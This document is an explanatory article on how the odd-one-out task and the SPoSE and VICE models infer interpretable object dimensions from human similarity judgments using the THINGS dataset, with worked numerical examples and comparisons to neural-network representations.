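# Inferring representational dimensions from odd-one-out judgments, in people and in neural networks

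## The odd-one-out task and the idea of a representational dimension

The odd-one-out task is a psychological experiment that measures how similar things seem to people. A judge sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two, which is equivalent to picking the most similar pair. Zheng, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing Interpretable Object Representations from Human Behavior*, give the example of an abacus, a beetle and a bison. Most people would presumably pick the abacus, which leaves the beetle and the bison as the most similar pair.

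One such choice carries little information. A person may have picked the abacus as the odd one out because it is not alive, because somebody made it, or because it has straight edges. These explanations predict different choices for other sets of objects, so a statistical model fitted to millions of choices can recover a few dozen properties, such as "animal-related" or "round", that account for most of the regularity in them. Researchers first did this to study people. They have since done it with artificial neural networks, using a network's internal activations to compute its choices among the same objects. They can then compare the properties that account for a network's choices with those that account for people's.

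In this literature, a representation is the information a mind, a brain or a network holds about an object that distinguishes it from other objects and guides what the system does next. Nobody can observe a mental representation directly, so psychologists infer it from behaviour. They usually write the result as an *embedding*, a table with a row for every object and a column for every property. Each column is a *dimension*, and the number in a cell is that object's *weight* on the dimension. On a dimension for redness, a tomato would have a high weight, a brick a medium weight and a glass of milk a weight of zero, meaning that redness plays no part in how people compare milk with other things.

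Calling a column a *representational* dimension implies that the judge takes into account the property it describes, not just that the object has it. A tomato contains water and costs less than a car, whether or not anybody considers those facts. In *Revealing the multidimensional mental representations of natural objects underlying human similarity judgments*, Hebart, Zheng and colleagues (2020) looked for what they call "core dimensions", the ones more useful than others for making sense of objects.

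### Earlier ways of finding dimensions

Multidimensional scaling starts from a *similarity matrix*, a table with the similarity of every pair of objects, and places the objects on a map, usually in two or three dimensions, so that similar ones lie close together. The similarities can come from ratings or from people arranging pictures on a screen. Hout, Goldinger and Brady (2014), in *MM-MDS*, used the arrangement method to build a database of 240 object categories with 16 or 17 photographs in each. The map shows which objects cluster, and *Examining Similarity Structure*, a review of such methods in brain imaging, describes scaling as an exploratory tool for visualising similarities. But it is a poor way to find out which properties make objects similar. Rotating the map changes none of the distances, so the distances don't determine where the axes should go, and the researcher has to guess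 from the picture what "left to right" might mean. Two or three axes are also very few for the whole range of everyday objects.

Another approach is to ask people to list an object's properties. Zheng and colleagues describe the landmark study, published by Ken McRae and colleagues in 2005, in which hundreds of participants listed a total of 2,526 properties for 541 objects. For a hammer, people might write that it is a tool, that it is heavy and that it is used to hammer nails. Barry Devereux and colleagues later extended the exercise to 638 objects and 5,929 properties. A property is either listed or not, so these lists don't show how strongly it applies, and people are inconsistent about what they mention. Muttenthaler, McClure and colleagues (2022) point out in *VICE* that someone may omit "is an animal" but include "is found in Florida". Few people would write that a tomato can be thrown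 unless they had a particular situation in mind.

Unlike lists of properties, ratings on a fixed set of dimensions record the degree to which something has each property. Jeffrey Binder and colleagues had people rate words on 65 dimensions, including sensory, motor, emotional and social ones, chosen because there was evidence that the brain represents them. But this method cannot reveal properties that the researchers did not think to include, and people find some properties hard to rate. Zheng and colleagues also argue that neither lists nor ratings offer a clear way to tell which properties people rely on when they do something with an object.

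Nobody names a property during the odd-one-out task. Riesenhuber (2020), in *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the work of Hebart and colleagues, considers this one of the task's main attractions, because a verbal description that suits one comparison may make no sense for the next. Someone names each dimension only at the end, by looking at the objects with the highest weights on it and deciding what they have in common.

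### Why three objects

A simpler experiment would show two objects and ask people to rate their similarity from 1 to 10. Muttenthaler and colleagues explain that people calibrate such scales differently, so one person's 7 is another's 5. Choosing among three options reduces this problem. They also compare the task with a design in which the judge sees a reference object and picks the most similar of several candidates. The reference may suggest a single criterion, so a judge who sees a tomato might rank the candidates by redness alone. Without a reference, the judge has three pairs to compare, and a single feature is less likely to be enough for all three. They speculate that the odd-one-out task therefore draws on more dimensions at once.

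The third object also provides a context for comparing the other two. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, people might pair a tomato with milk when the third object is a table, since both are food, but perhaps not when it is wine, because milk and wine go together better. With a lipstick and a rock, the tomato could go with the lipstick (both are red) or the rock (both are good for throwing). Zheng and colleagues treat each combination as representing one of the many situations in which a person might encounter the object.

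Amos Tversky reported in 1977 that how similar two things seem depends on what else is shown. In the version of this effect that Yearsley, Pothos and colleagues describe, people choose which option is most like a target, and adding an option that groups with one of the existing options makes people less likely to choose that existing option. Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found that people reliably judged a target more similar to A than to B, more similar to B than to C, and more similar to C than to A, a cycle that no fixed set of similarity scores can produce.

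So "the similarity of tomato and milk" has no single value until somebody says which contexts count. The convention in this research is to count all of them equally. Hebart, Contier and colleagues (2023), in *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations*, define the similarity of two objects *i* and *j* as the probability that a judge groups them together, averaged over every possible third object *k*:

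similarity(*i*, *j*) = average over all *k* of P(*k* is the odd one out, given *i*, *j* and *k*)

Every triplet contains three pairs, only one of which is grouped together, so the average of this quantity over all pairs is exactly one third for any set of objects. A pair's score therefore depends on the other objects in the set. Two dogs will score lower in a set full of dogs than in a set full of furniture, because the third object is more often another dog that may be grouped with one of them instead. To measure how alike two animals seem among animals, a researcher can restrict *k* to animals, as Hebart and colleagues do for comparisons within a category.

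One can measure the quantity directly for a small set of objects. Zheng and colleagues showed people all 17,296 possible triplets of 48 objects and collected two or three answers for each, so every pair appeared with all 46 possible third objects. A set of 1,854 objects has about 1.06 billion triplets, which is too many to test them all.

### The THINGS objects and the people who judged them

The 1,854 objects come from THINGS, a database that Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) built by sampling systematically from concrete American English nouns that one can picture and name. They searched the web for photographs and kept 26,107, at least 12 for each concept. The objects range from aardvark to zucchini and include substances such as sand, as well as faces and body parts. *THINGSplus*, a later extension of the database, explains why systematic sampling was needed. Researchers who pick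 objects by hand risk an unrepresentative selection, and ImageNet, the large collection on which many image classifiers train, has a more or less arbitrary choice of objects and many photographs too poor for psychology. It has a great many dogs and no category for people. THINGS is also biased, because the number of objects of each kind depends on how many nouns American English has for them, so a language with more nouns for tools and fewer for desserts would give a different sample.

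In the odd-one-out task, the researchers showed one photograph for each concept, without a label or caption. Strictly, the judgments are therefore about 1,854 photographs, and the colour of the car in the picture may influence a choice in a way that the word "car" would not. Other kinds of stimuli need their own data. *Comparing the Multidimensional Mental Representations of Object Images and Object Nouns* reports over 1.3 million choices among nouns, and *Core dimensions of human material perception* reports over 1.8 million among photographs of materials.

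The judges were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They earned 10 cents for 20 trials. In each trial, they saw three pictures side by side and clicked on the odd one out. They were instructed to focus on the objects in the pictures, but were not given a rule for choosing between them. Half of the answers took less than 2.85 seconds.

| | First release (2019) | Full collection (2023) |
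|---|---|---|
| Choices kept | 1,450,119 | 4,699,160 |
| Share of all possible triplets | about 0.14% | about 0.44% |
| Choices removed | 137,281 (8.65%) | 818,240 (14.83%) |
| Workers kept | about 5,000 | 12,340 |

The full collection includes the earlier choices. In both rounds the researchers excluded people who answered too fast or too repetitively. For the 2023 collection, they excluded workers for speed if, in at least five batches of 20 trials, they gave more than a quarter of their answers in under 0.8 seconds and more than half in under 1.1 seconds. They also excluded workers who reported more than three different ages. Hebart and colleagues had fixed some of these criteria in advance and adjusted others to balance the quality of the data against the amount discarded. These rules would miss a careless worker who took three seconds per answer and varied their choices.

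What the dimensions can mean depends on who makes the judgments. Muttenthaler and colleagues warn that dimensions from American Mechanical Turk workers may reflect that population's biases, and that a chef might sort food quite differently.

Hebart and colleagues balanced the random triplets so that each pair of objects would appear about equally often. Even in the full dataset, that was only about eight times on average, although any of 1,852 other objects could complete the triplet. Eight answers are far too few to estimate a probability for one pair, so the similarity matrix for all 1,854 objects comes from a model's predicted choices. The model can make these predictions only because people's choices about one object, such as a beetle, are informative about their choices for another, such as an ant.

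### How well any model could do

People disagree about many triplets, and the same person may answer differently on another occasion, so no model can predict every choice. The best score any model could reach is called the *noise ceiling*. To estimate it, researchers show many people the same triplets, find the share who gave the most popular answer to each, and average those shares, because a model can do no better than predict the most popular answer every time. Zheng and colleagues collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 triplets, kept the 614 triplets that still had at least 20 answers after quality control, and estimated a ceiling of 67.3%. Three sets of 1,000 triplets in the 2023 collection gave estimates between 67.7% and 68.9%. A model that predicts about two choices in three therefore has almost no room to improve, while guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Hebart and colleagues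 add that their procedure slightly overestimates the ceiling, because in a finite sample the most popular answer is partly popular by chance.

People who saw the same triplet twice, 16 to 20 trials apart, made the same choice 86.3% of the time. Some may have remembered their first answer, so this is an upper bound on their consistency. The gap between 68% and 86% still suggests that much of the disagreement is between people who are each fairly consistent. An embedding fitted to everyone's pooled choices describes an average, so it cannot explain those differences.

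### What one similarity score leaves out

The standard way to compare two systems is *representational similarity analysis* (RSA). A researcher computes a similarity matrix for each system over the same objects, takes the entries on one side of the diagonal (the other side repeats them) and correlates the two lists. The systems only need to share the objects, so the method can compare a person's judgments with brain activity or the units of a network. Mur, Meys and colleagues (2013) used it in *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* to show that objects which evoke similar activity in the human inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, also tend to look similar to people. The result of an RSA depends on the chosen measure of similarity and on how the recorded units are weighted, which in the classical form is equally.

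A larger difficulty remains even when those decisions are sound, as an invented example shows. A person compares a fire engine, a school bus, a tomato and a banana, giving each pair one point for being the same kind of thing and one for having the same colour. One network responds only to colour, and another only to kind.

| Pair | Person | Colour network | Kind network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire engine, school bus | 1 | 0 | 1 |
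| Tomato, banana | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fire engine, tomato | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| School bus, banana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fire engine, banana | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| School bus, tomato | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each network's scores correlate with the person's at exactly 0.5. By this measure the two networks are equally human-like, yet they have no property in common, and their scores correlate with each other at −0.5. The reasons for a correlation are even harder to separate with real objects, because their properties tend to occur together. Plants are mostly green, for example, so a network that sorts by colour and a person who sorts by kind will agree about many pairs of plants. The correlation can therefore be high whether or not the network and the person use the same property.

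## How choices are turned into dimensions

In 2019, Zheng and colleagues introduced Sparse Positive Similarity Embedding (SPoSE), a method for inferring dimensions from odd-one-out choices. Its input is a list of triplets, each marked with the pair that the judge grouped together. The list identifies each object only by a number, such as 117 for the beetle, and includes no photographs or names. The output is an embedding with a row for each of the 1,854 objects.

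The first release contained 1.45 million choices, with each object appearing in about 2,350 triplets. That is enough to estimate a few dozen weights per object, provided that the same few dozen properties account for people's choices about all objects.

### From weights to a choice

Every weight in SPoSE is zero or positive. Zheng and colleagues wanted each weight to express how much of a property an object has and how much that property influences people's choices. A negative amount of "animal" would be hard to interpret.

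To score the similarity of two objects, the model multiplies their weights on each dimension and adds up the results. Mathematicians call this the *dot product*. If *x*(*i*, *f*) is the weight of object *i* on dimension *f*, and there are *p* dimensions, the score is

S(*i*, *j*) = *x*(*i*, 1) × *x*(*j*, 1) + *x*(*i*, 2) × *x*(*j*, 2) + … + *x*(*i*, *p*) × *x*(*j*, *p*)

A property adds to the score only if both objects have it. A dog and a glass of milk both lack redness, but this doesn't make them more similar in the model. It would in a model based on distances, because two objects with no redness sit at the same point on the red axis. Zheng and colleagues also tried straight-line distances instead of dot products, and the predictions were similar but slightly worse overall.

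The model then converts the scores of the three pairs into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

P(*i* and *j* grouped) = exp S(*i*, *j*) / [exp S(*i*, *j*) + exp S(*i*, *k*) + exp S(*j*, *k*)]

Taking exponentials makes every term positive, and dividing each by their sum makes the three probabilities add up to one. Later work uses the same formula. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025), which uses the published SPoSE embedding as a human standard for language models, presents it under its statistical name, the multinomial logit.

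Suppose that there are just three dimensions, and that a dog, a lobster and a tomato have these invented weights:

| | Animal | Food | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobster | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tomato | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The dog and the lobster share only the first property, so their score is 2 × 1 = 2. The lobster and the tomato score 1.5 for food and 1.5 for redness, for a total of 3. The dog and the tomato share no properties, so they score 0.

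| Pair grouped | Odd one out | Score | Exponential of score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobster, tomato | Dog | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| Dog, lobster | Tomato | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 |
| Dog, tomato | Lobster | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The model therefore predicts that about 71% of judges will pick the dog. About a quarter will pick the tomato, because the lobster is an animal as well as a red food.

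Larger weights make the choice more predictable. Doubling every weight in the example multiplies every score by four and raises the probability of picking the dog from 0.71 to 0.98. Zheng and colleagues set no upper limit on the weights, so the model can represent two objects that people nearly always group together, whatever the third one is. The lack of a limit also allows some properties to count for more than others. In their example, redness is more salient than being string-like, so people might group two very red objects even though another possible pair are both string-like.

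Sparsity means that most weights are zero. Combined with the dot product, this makes the model's choice depend on different things for different kinds of triplet. When two objects belong to the same category and the third doesn't, the choice depends largely on how many properties they share. When all three belong to the same category, they share most of their properties, so the choice depends on how much of each property they have. Suppose a dog has a weight of 2 on "animal", a parrot 1.5 and a coral 0.5. Ignoring all other dimensions, the scores are 3 for the dog and the parrot, 1 for the dog and the coral, and 0.75 for the parrot and the coral, so the coral is the odd one out with a probability of 0.81. Three unrelated objects may have so little in common that a single weak resemblance can determine the choice. Psychologists have traditionally distinguished theories that count common features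 from theories that measure positions on continuous scales, and Zheng and colleagues describe SPoSE as a blend of the two.

### Fitting the weights

In practice, the researchers know the choices and have to find the weights. They start with random weights and measure how badly these predict the data. The loss for one choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to it. In the example, the loss is 0.35 if the judge picks the dog, 1.35 if the judge picks the tomato and 3.35 if the judge picks the lobster. A model that guessed would have a loss of 1.10 each time. Adding up the losses for all the choices gives the *negative log-likelihood*, and SPoSE minimises this sum plus a penalty:

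loss = −Σ log P(pair that the judge chose) + λ × (sum of all the weights in the embedding)

The formula in the 2019 paper has no minus sign in front of the logarithms. Minimising it as printed would produce the worst possible predictions, so the omission must be a mistake.

The last term is the *L1 penalty*, and λ (lambda) sets its strength. A weight stays above zero only if it improves the predictions by more than it adds to the penalty. This makes the weights sparse, while Zheng and colleagues impose non-negativity as a separate constraint. *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* (2026), which uses SPoSE dimensions in work on multimodal models, incorrectly attributes both properties to the penalty.

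In Bayesian terms, the penalty is a prior belief that most weights are close to zero, and SPoSE finds the most probable value for each weight. Its Bayesian successor, VICE, also estimates how uncertain each value is.

Zheng and colleagues minimised the loss with Adam, a standard algorithm for training neural networks that repeatedly changes all the weights in small steps. If a judge picks the dog in the example, a step based on that choice raises the lobster's weights for food and redness, which it shares with the tomato, and lowers its weight for "animal", which it shares with the dog. Other triplets change the same weights in other directions. Zheng and colleagues ran the algorithm through the training data 1,000 times. Because it may stop at a solution that no small step can improve even though a better one exists, they repeated the fit from other random starting points and got very similar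 results.

If λ, the strength of the penalty, is too small, the embedding will fit accidents of the particular choices in the data, and if it is too large, real properties will disappear. Zheng and colleagues set aside 10% of the choices, fitted the model to the other 90% with values of λ between 0.0070 and 0.0100, and kept 0.008, which gave the lowest loss on the 10%. This value has little meaning outside their software. The printed formula sums the losses over 1.3 million choices, so a λ of 0.008 would have almost no effect in it, and the program presumably scaled the loss and the penalty differently.

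The researchers chose to start with 90 columns, more than they expected to need. The fitting left many of these almost empty, with an average weight below 0.02. In the fullest column, the average weight was 0.64 and the highest was 2.3. They deleted the near-empty columns and kept 49. The typical object had non-zero weights on 14 of the 49, with a range of 3 to 29 across objects.

Zheng and colleagues explain the empty columns by showing that the L1 penalty favours merging columns that are nearly alike. Suppose two columns are identical and two objects each have a weight of 1 on both. Together the columns contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the pair's score. A single column with weights of about 1.41 (the square root of 2) contributes the same, since 1.41 × 1.41 is about 2, but each object now adds 1.41 to the penalty instead of 2. Fitting therefore favours the merged embedding, which makes the same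 predictions with a penalty 29% smaller. A penalty on the squares of the weights would not have this effect, because each object would add 2 to it in either case.

If the two columns differ slightly, merging them makes the predictions slightly worse, and whether they merge depends on how this loss compares with the reduction in the sparsity penalty. SPoSE may therefore combine two properties that people distinguish if the properties nearly always occur together. Zheng and colleagues argue that no method could easily separate such properties with the available data, and that a few merged dimensions may be easier to interpret than many near-duplicates.

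### Why the columns can be read

The dot products alone don't determine the columns. As with the maps in multidimensional scaling, rotating all the objects together about the origin doesn't change the dot products, so the model's predictions stay the same. But each new column is a mixture of the old ones and may no longer correspond to any property a person could name.

In the example with the dog, the lobster and the tomato, we can rotate the "food" and "red" dimensions by 45 degrees by replacing them with two new columns. One is their sum and the other is their difference (red minus food), each divided by the square root of 2.

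| | Animal | Sum of food and red | Difference of red and food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Lobster | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Tomato | 0 | 2.12 | 0 |

The scores are still 2, 3 and 0, so the predictions are identical. The total of the weights has fallen from 8 to about 6.5, and the last column is empty. SPoSE would therefore favor this version, with a single dimension for "red food". This is reasonable, because food and redness always go together in these three objects, so no choice among them could show that the two are separate properties.

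We can now add a fire engine, with a weight of 2 for redness only, and a banana, with a weight of 2 for food only. The same rotation gives the fire engine 1.41 in both new columns, but it gives the banana 1.41 in the sum column and −1.41 in the difference column. SPoSE doesn't allow negative weights, so it rules out this rotation. Any other rotation that mixes the two columns also gives at least one of the two objects a negative weight, so only the original "food" and "red" columns remain, in either order.

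The same reasoning works for any number of dimensions. If each dimension has at least one object with a weight on that dimension alone, then every rotation that mixes the columns produces a negative number somewhere. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The published embedding doesn't strictly meet it, since every object has at least three non-zero weights, so non-negativity may still allow small rotations. The L1 penalty helps choose among these because rotating the axes changes the sum of the weights. Rotation doesn't change the sum of their squares, so a penalty on squares could not favour one set of axes over another.

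Non-negativity has a similar effect in other methods. *Non-negative Contrastive Learning* (2024) applied the constraint to the features that neural networks learn by comparing inputs, and reported sparser features that were easier to tell apart. The paper also includes proofs about when the data determine the features, a property called *identifiability*. In *Similarity-based representation factorization for revealing interpretable dimensions in representational data*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) use the constraint to extract dimensions directly from a similarity matrix. They point out that it favours dimensions that add up like parts. Since no contribution can be negative, none can cancel another, so one can explain a pair's score by listing what the two objects have in common.

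More data can separate properties that a smaller dataset leaves mixed. When Hebart and colleagues refitted SPoSE to the full collection of 4.70 million choices, one of the mixed dimensions from the earlier embedding split into "plant-related" and "green". Most plants are green, so only choices involving the exceptions can separate the two properties, and the larger collection included more of those choices.

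Still, the constraints are assumptions about what a dimension is like, and they suit a property such as "animal", which many objects lack altogether, better than a scale with two meaningful ends. If people group light things together and heavy things together, SPoSE needs one column for lightness and another for heaviness, because a column adds nothing to the similarity of two objects that both score zero on it. The number of columns can therefore exceed the number of scales that people use.

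### Properties that leave no trace

Some properties cannot appear in the embedding. Adding the same constant *c* to the scores of all three pairs multiplies each exponential in the softmax by exp(*c*), which cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

If the dog, the lobster and the tomato each have a weight of 1 on a fourth property, each pair's score rises by one, from 2, 0 and 3 to 3, 1 and 4. The probabilities stay the same, but the sum of the weights rises by 3, so the fitting procedure will remove the new property.

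Odd-one-out choices cannot reveal a property that all 1,854 THINGS objects share equally. For example, all of them are concrete, photographable things. People may well represent the difference between a concrete thing and an abstract idea such as justice, but choices among these objects cannot show it. An embedding describes the properties that distinguish the objects in a particular set, so adding other objects could reveal new dimensions.

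Only differences between scores affect the choices, so the scores have no meaningful zero. The dog and the tomato score 0 in the example, but this doesn't show that people see no similarity between them.

### Predictions for new triplets

Zheng and colleagues tested SPoSE on the 614 triplets from their noise-ceiling study, none of which they had used to fit the model. SPoSE predicted 63.7% of the answers. Guessing would get 33.3% right and the noise ceiling was 67.3%, so SPoSE achieved about nine tenths of the possible improvement over guessing.

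They compared it with two kinds of vectors built from large collections of text. One kind represents the separate senses of a word, so that a file for smoothing metal has a different vector from a file for papers. The other kind, non-negative sparse embedding (NNSE), applies constraints like those of SPoSE to word vectors. The table gives the share of answers that each predicted and, in the last column, a correlation explained below with the test on 48 objects.

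| | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, 48 objects | Similarity correlation, 48 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPoSE, 49 dimensions | 0.637 | 0.592 | 0.899 |
| Word senses, 300 dimensions | 0.493 | 0.425 | 0.389 |
| Word senses, 50 dimensions | 0.486 | 0.400 | 0.295 |
| NNSE, 2,500 dimensions | 0.491 | 0.412 | 0.256 |
| NNSE, 50 dimensions | 0.397 | 0.331 | 0.005 |

The NNSE vocabulary covers only 1,097 of the objects, so NNSE's accuracy in the first column is based on 129 triplets. On all 614 triplets, the best text-derived vectors reached 49.3%.

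The comparison favours SPoSE, because Zheng and colleagues had fitted it to 1.3 million choices of the same kind, whereas the text vectors came from texts alone. Using those choices to adjust the weight of each text dimension might have narrowed the gap. The result shows that unadjusted text vectors predict the choices much less well than SPoSE does, but it doesn't show that text lacks the information people use in the task.

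A random test triplet may also be easy for SPoSE if the training data contain other choices about the same pairs. The test on 48 objects removed this advantage. Zheng and colleagues took one object from each of 48 common categories and used answers to every possible triplet of them. Before testing, they refitted SPoSE without any triplet that contained two or more of the 48 objects. Random sampling would put only about 2,800 such triplets in the data, so little data was lost. The remaining data contained no direct comparisons among the 48, so SPoSE had to predict those choices from how people had compared each of the 48 with the other 1,806 objects.

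SPoSE predicted 59.2% of the answers in this test. The triplets were harder than random ones because no two objects in a triplet belonged to similar categories. Each triplet had only two or three answers, too few to estimate the ceiling well, and the 67.3% ceiling for random triplets may not apply here.

Zheng and colleagues also used the 48 objects to test the predicted similarity matrix. Across all pairs, the similarities measured from people's answers correlated at 0.899 with those SPoSE predicted. This looks much better than 59.2% accuracy because each of the 1,128 measured similarities averages about 115 answers, so much of the disagreement about single triplets cancels out. *How the mind sees the world* describes the result as close to the noise ceiling. The result is also the best evidence that researchers can fill in a complete similarity matrix from a small sample of triplets.

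Collecting more choices has not improved overall accuracy. Hebart and colleagues report 64.6% for the original SPoSE embedding and 64.1% for the 66-dimensional embedding fitted to the full collection. But the additional data helped with finer distinctions. The new embedding better predicted seven of eight sets of similarity ratings for objects within a category, such as animals or vehicles. Random triplets rarely contain three animals, so accuracy on random triplets depends little on how well an embedding distinguishes one animal from another.

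### One embedding for every judge

SPoSE assumes that all judges share the same weights, and it treats any departure from the most likely choice as chance. Zheng and colleagues say that they do not distinguish inconsistency within one person from differences between people, because they pooled many people's answers.

In pooled data, disagreement between judges can look the same as indecision within each judge. Suppose that half the judges follow the example with the dog, the lobster and the tomato, and the other half give twice as much weight to being an animal. For them, the dog and the lobster score 4 instead of 2, and the probability of picking the tomato is 0.72. In the pooled data, the tomato and the dog each get about 49% of the answers. SPoSE would describe a single population that can hardly decide between the tomato and the dog, although every judge has a clear preference.

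The noise ceiling of 67.3% applies only to models that make the same prediction for everybody. A model that adapted to each person could exceed it, perhaps by a lot, since Hebart and colleagues found that people repeated their own choices 86.3% of the time.

Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, tested such a model on odd-one-out judgments of faces. All the judges share one embedding of the faces, but each has a personal set of positive multipliers that make some dimensions count for more and others for less. The model estimated these multipliers from 20 triplets per person and then predicted the person's other choices. Accuracy rose from 58.8% for a model that treats everyone alike to 65.0%, and the improvement was similar for faces the person had not judged before. Allowing the model to also reverse a dimension for some people gave no clear further benefit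 for these judgments. In another collection of face triplets, where the judges agreed closely, the personal multipliers improved accuracy by one percentage point at most. So how much SPoSE loses by pooling its judges probably depends on the objects and the people, and results for faces cannot establish how much it loses for THINGS.

### Context as competition between pairs

In SPoSE, a pair's score does not depend on the third object. The third object affects the predicted choice only through the two other pairs it forms, whose scores are compared with the first pair's.

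This is enough to explain some effects of context. For example, a tomato might have a weight of 1.5 for "food", a glass of milk 1 for "food" and 1 for "drink", and a glass of white wine 1 for "food" and 2 for "drink". The tomato and the milk then have a similarity score of 1.5. If the third object is a table that shares no properties with either, people should group the tomato and the milk with a probability of 0.69. If it is the wine, the probability falls to 0.15, because the milk and the wine score 3 while the score for the tomato and the milk stays the same.

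The model also explains why a property can matter in one triplet and not in another. Being an animal strongly affects the choice between a dog, a parrot and a hammer, but it has no effect when all three objects are animals to the same degree, because it then adds equally to the score of every pair.

In SPoSE, the third object can't change how much a property counts. Seeing a lipstick next to a tomato may draw a judge's attention to colour, and seeing a rock may make them think of throwing, but the tomato's redness has the same weight in both cases. If attention does shift in this way, the fitted weight is an average over the roughly 2,350 triplets in which the object appeared.

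Because the scores are fixed, SPoSE also cannot reproduce cycles of preference like the one that Goldstone, Medin and Halberstadt found. The high accuracy on random triplets suggests that such cycles are not a large part of the data, but an effect that appears only in special combinations would barely change that accuracy.

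## How the number of dimensions is chosen and checked

The first SPoSE embedding has 49 columns partly because of decisions Zheng and colleagues made. A different cut-off for near-empty columns could have given a different number, and they had no rule for telling when the number had settled. In 11 further runs on the same data from different random starting points, they got between 47 and 50 columns. Across pairs of runs, an average of 38.75 columns in one run had a counterpart in the other with a correlation of at least 0.8, which left about ten without a close match.

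Muttenthaler and colleagues also object that the L1 penalty shrinks large weights as well as pushing small ones to zero. For any one object, 6 to 11 dominant dimensions account for most of SPoSE's predictive performance, and these dimensions differ from object to object. Making the embedding sparser requires a stronger penalty, which may shrink the dominant weights too much. Their method, VICE, uses SPoSE's formula for turning weights into choices, but it fits the weights differently and has explicit rules for which dimensions to drop and when to stop fitting.

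### A mean and a standard deviation for every weight

SPoSE finds one number for each weight, while VICE finds the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) that describes which values are plausible given the choices. If a tomato's weight for redness has a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, people almost certainly treat tomatoes as red. A weight with a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.2 could easily be zero.

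VICE, like SPoSE, allows no negative weights, but a bell curve extends below zero. VICE therefore replaces negative values with zero before computing a score, using a function called the *rectified linear unit* (ReLU). In the example, 31% of the second weight's curve lies below zero, so that weight has a 31% chance of being zero.

SPoSE's penalty corresponds to an exponential prior, whose density peaks at zero and falls at a constant rate from there. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the weights on the two most important SPoSE dimensions did not follow this pattern. Most objects had weights close to zero, and the rest were spread thinly over a wide range. This makes sense for a property such as "animal", which most objects lack and the others have to very different degrees.

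VICE's *spike-and-slab prior* approximates this shape by mixing two bell curves centred on zero, a narrow spike for objects that lack the property and a wide slab for objects that have it. In the best settings for the THINGS data, the spike had a standard deviation of 0.125 and 60% of the total probability, and the slab had a standard deviation of 0.5. With negative values set to zero, this prior puts about 70% of weights below 0.1 and about 0.9% above 1. An exponential with the same share below 0.1 would put only about five weights in a million above 1. An exponential prior can fit many near-zero weights or a reasonable number of large ones, but it describes data with both poorly.

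The new prior still penalises large weights. Its slab is a bell curve, so the penalty grows with the square of the weight, and Muttenthaler and colleagues note that it penalises large weights much more than small ones. The new prior mainly changes the treatment of moderate weights, which an exponential prior makes implausible if it also has to account for all the zeros.

### Fitting the bell curves

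Ideally, one would calculate the posterior, which is the probability of every possible embedding given the choices. This is impractical with 1,854 objects and dozens of columns. *Variational inference* instead searches a simpler family of distributions for the member closest to the posterior. In VICE, that family consists of a separate bell curve for each weight, and closeness means a low Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Minimising the divergence is equivalent to minimising the average of this quantity over embeddings *X* drawn from the bell curves:

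loss = (1/*n*) × [log *q*(*X*) − log *p*(*X*)] − (1/*n*) × Σ log P(pair that the judge chose, given *X*)

Here *n* is the number of choices, *q* is the density of the bell curves and *p* is the prior. The last term measures how badly the embedding predicts the choices, as in SPoSE. The terms in brackets raise the loss when a bell curve is narrow, which makes log *q* larger, or when a weight is implausible under the prior, which makes log *p* smaller. A weight's standard deviation therefore becomes small only if a precise value for that weight improves the predictions.

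At each fitting step, the program draws a random number for every weight, multiplies it by the weight's standard deviation and adds the weight's mean. It sets negative results to zero, predicts a batch of choices and adjusts the means and standard deviations to reduce the loss. After fitting, Muttenthaler and colleagues averaged the predicted probabilities over 50 such draws. Researchers who need a single embedding use the means.

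VICE gives every weight its own curve, so it treats the uncertainty about one weight as independent of the uncertainty about the others. It cannot represent, for example, that a tomato's weight for "food" is probably high if its weight for "red" is low. Approximations of this kind generally understate uncertainty, so the standard deviations are probably somewhat too small.

### Dropping columns and stopping

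VICE starts with more columns than it should need, 100 in the original experiments. It deletes a column if five or fewer objects have at least a 95% probability of a weight above zero in that column.

Without a correction, this count would be too high. If a column were meaningless and each of the 1,854 objects still had a 5% chance of passing the test, about 93 would pass. Muttenthaler and colleagues therefore control the *false discovery rate*, which means that at most 5% of the objects that pass are expected to be mistakes.

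VICE's threshold of five objects comes from studies in which people list the properties of things. Both this threshold and the 95% cut-off are conventions, so VICE still uses arbitrary cut-offs, but they have a meaning outside the software, unlike SPoSE's minimum average weight of 0.02. Because of the five-object threshold, VICE cannot find a property that only three or four of the objects have.

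Fitting stops when the number of surviving columns has not changed for 500 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training data), even if individual weights are still changing. The starting number of columns seems to matter little as long as it is large enough, since preliminary runs with different starting numbers produced similar embeddings.

### The comparison over 20 random starts

Muttenthaler and colleagues compared VICE and SPoSE on three sets of odd-one-out choices. The first was the original THINGS release of about 1.5 million choices. The second had about 800,000 choices among 2,372 adjectives, and the third covered all 7,140 possible triplets of 36 foods. They fitted each model from 20 random starting points and ran every fit for 2,000 epochs, so that neither method could benefit from its stopping rule.

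In the table, the reproducible share is the average percentage of a run's dimensions that correlate above 0.8 with their best match in the other runs. The accuracies are for one representative run of each method.

| | THINGS | Adjectives | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions, VICE | 44 | 21 | 5 |
| Dimensions, SPoSE | 52 | 22 | 16 |
| Reproducible share, VICE | 87.0% | 76.8% | 87.4% |
| Reproducible share, SPoSE | 81.3% | 71.6% | 62.9% |
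| Accuracy, VICE | 0.638 | 0.559 | 0.693 |
| Accuracy, SPoSE | 0.637 | 0.562 | 0.698 |
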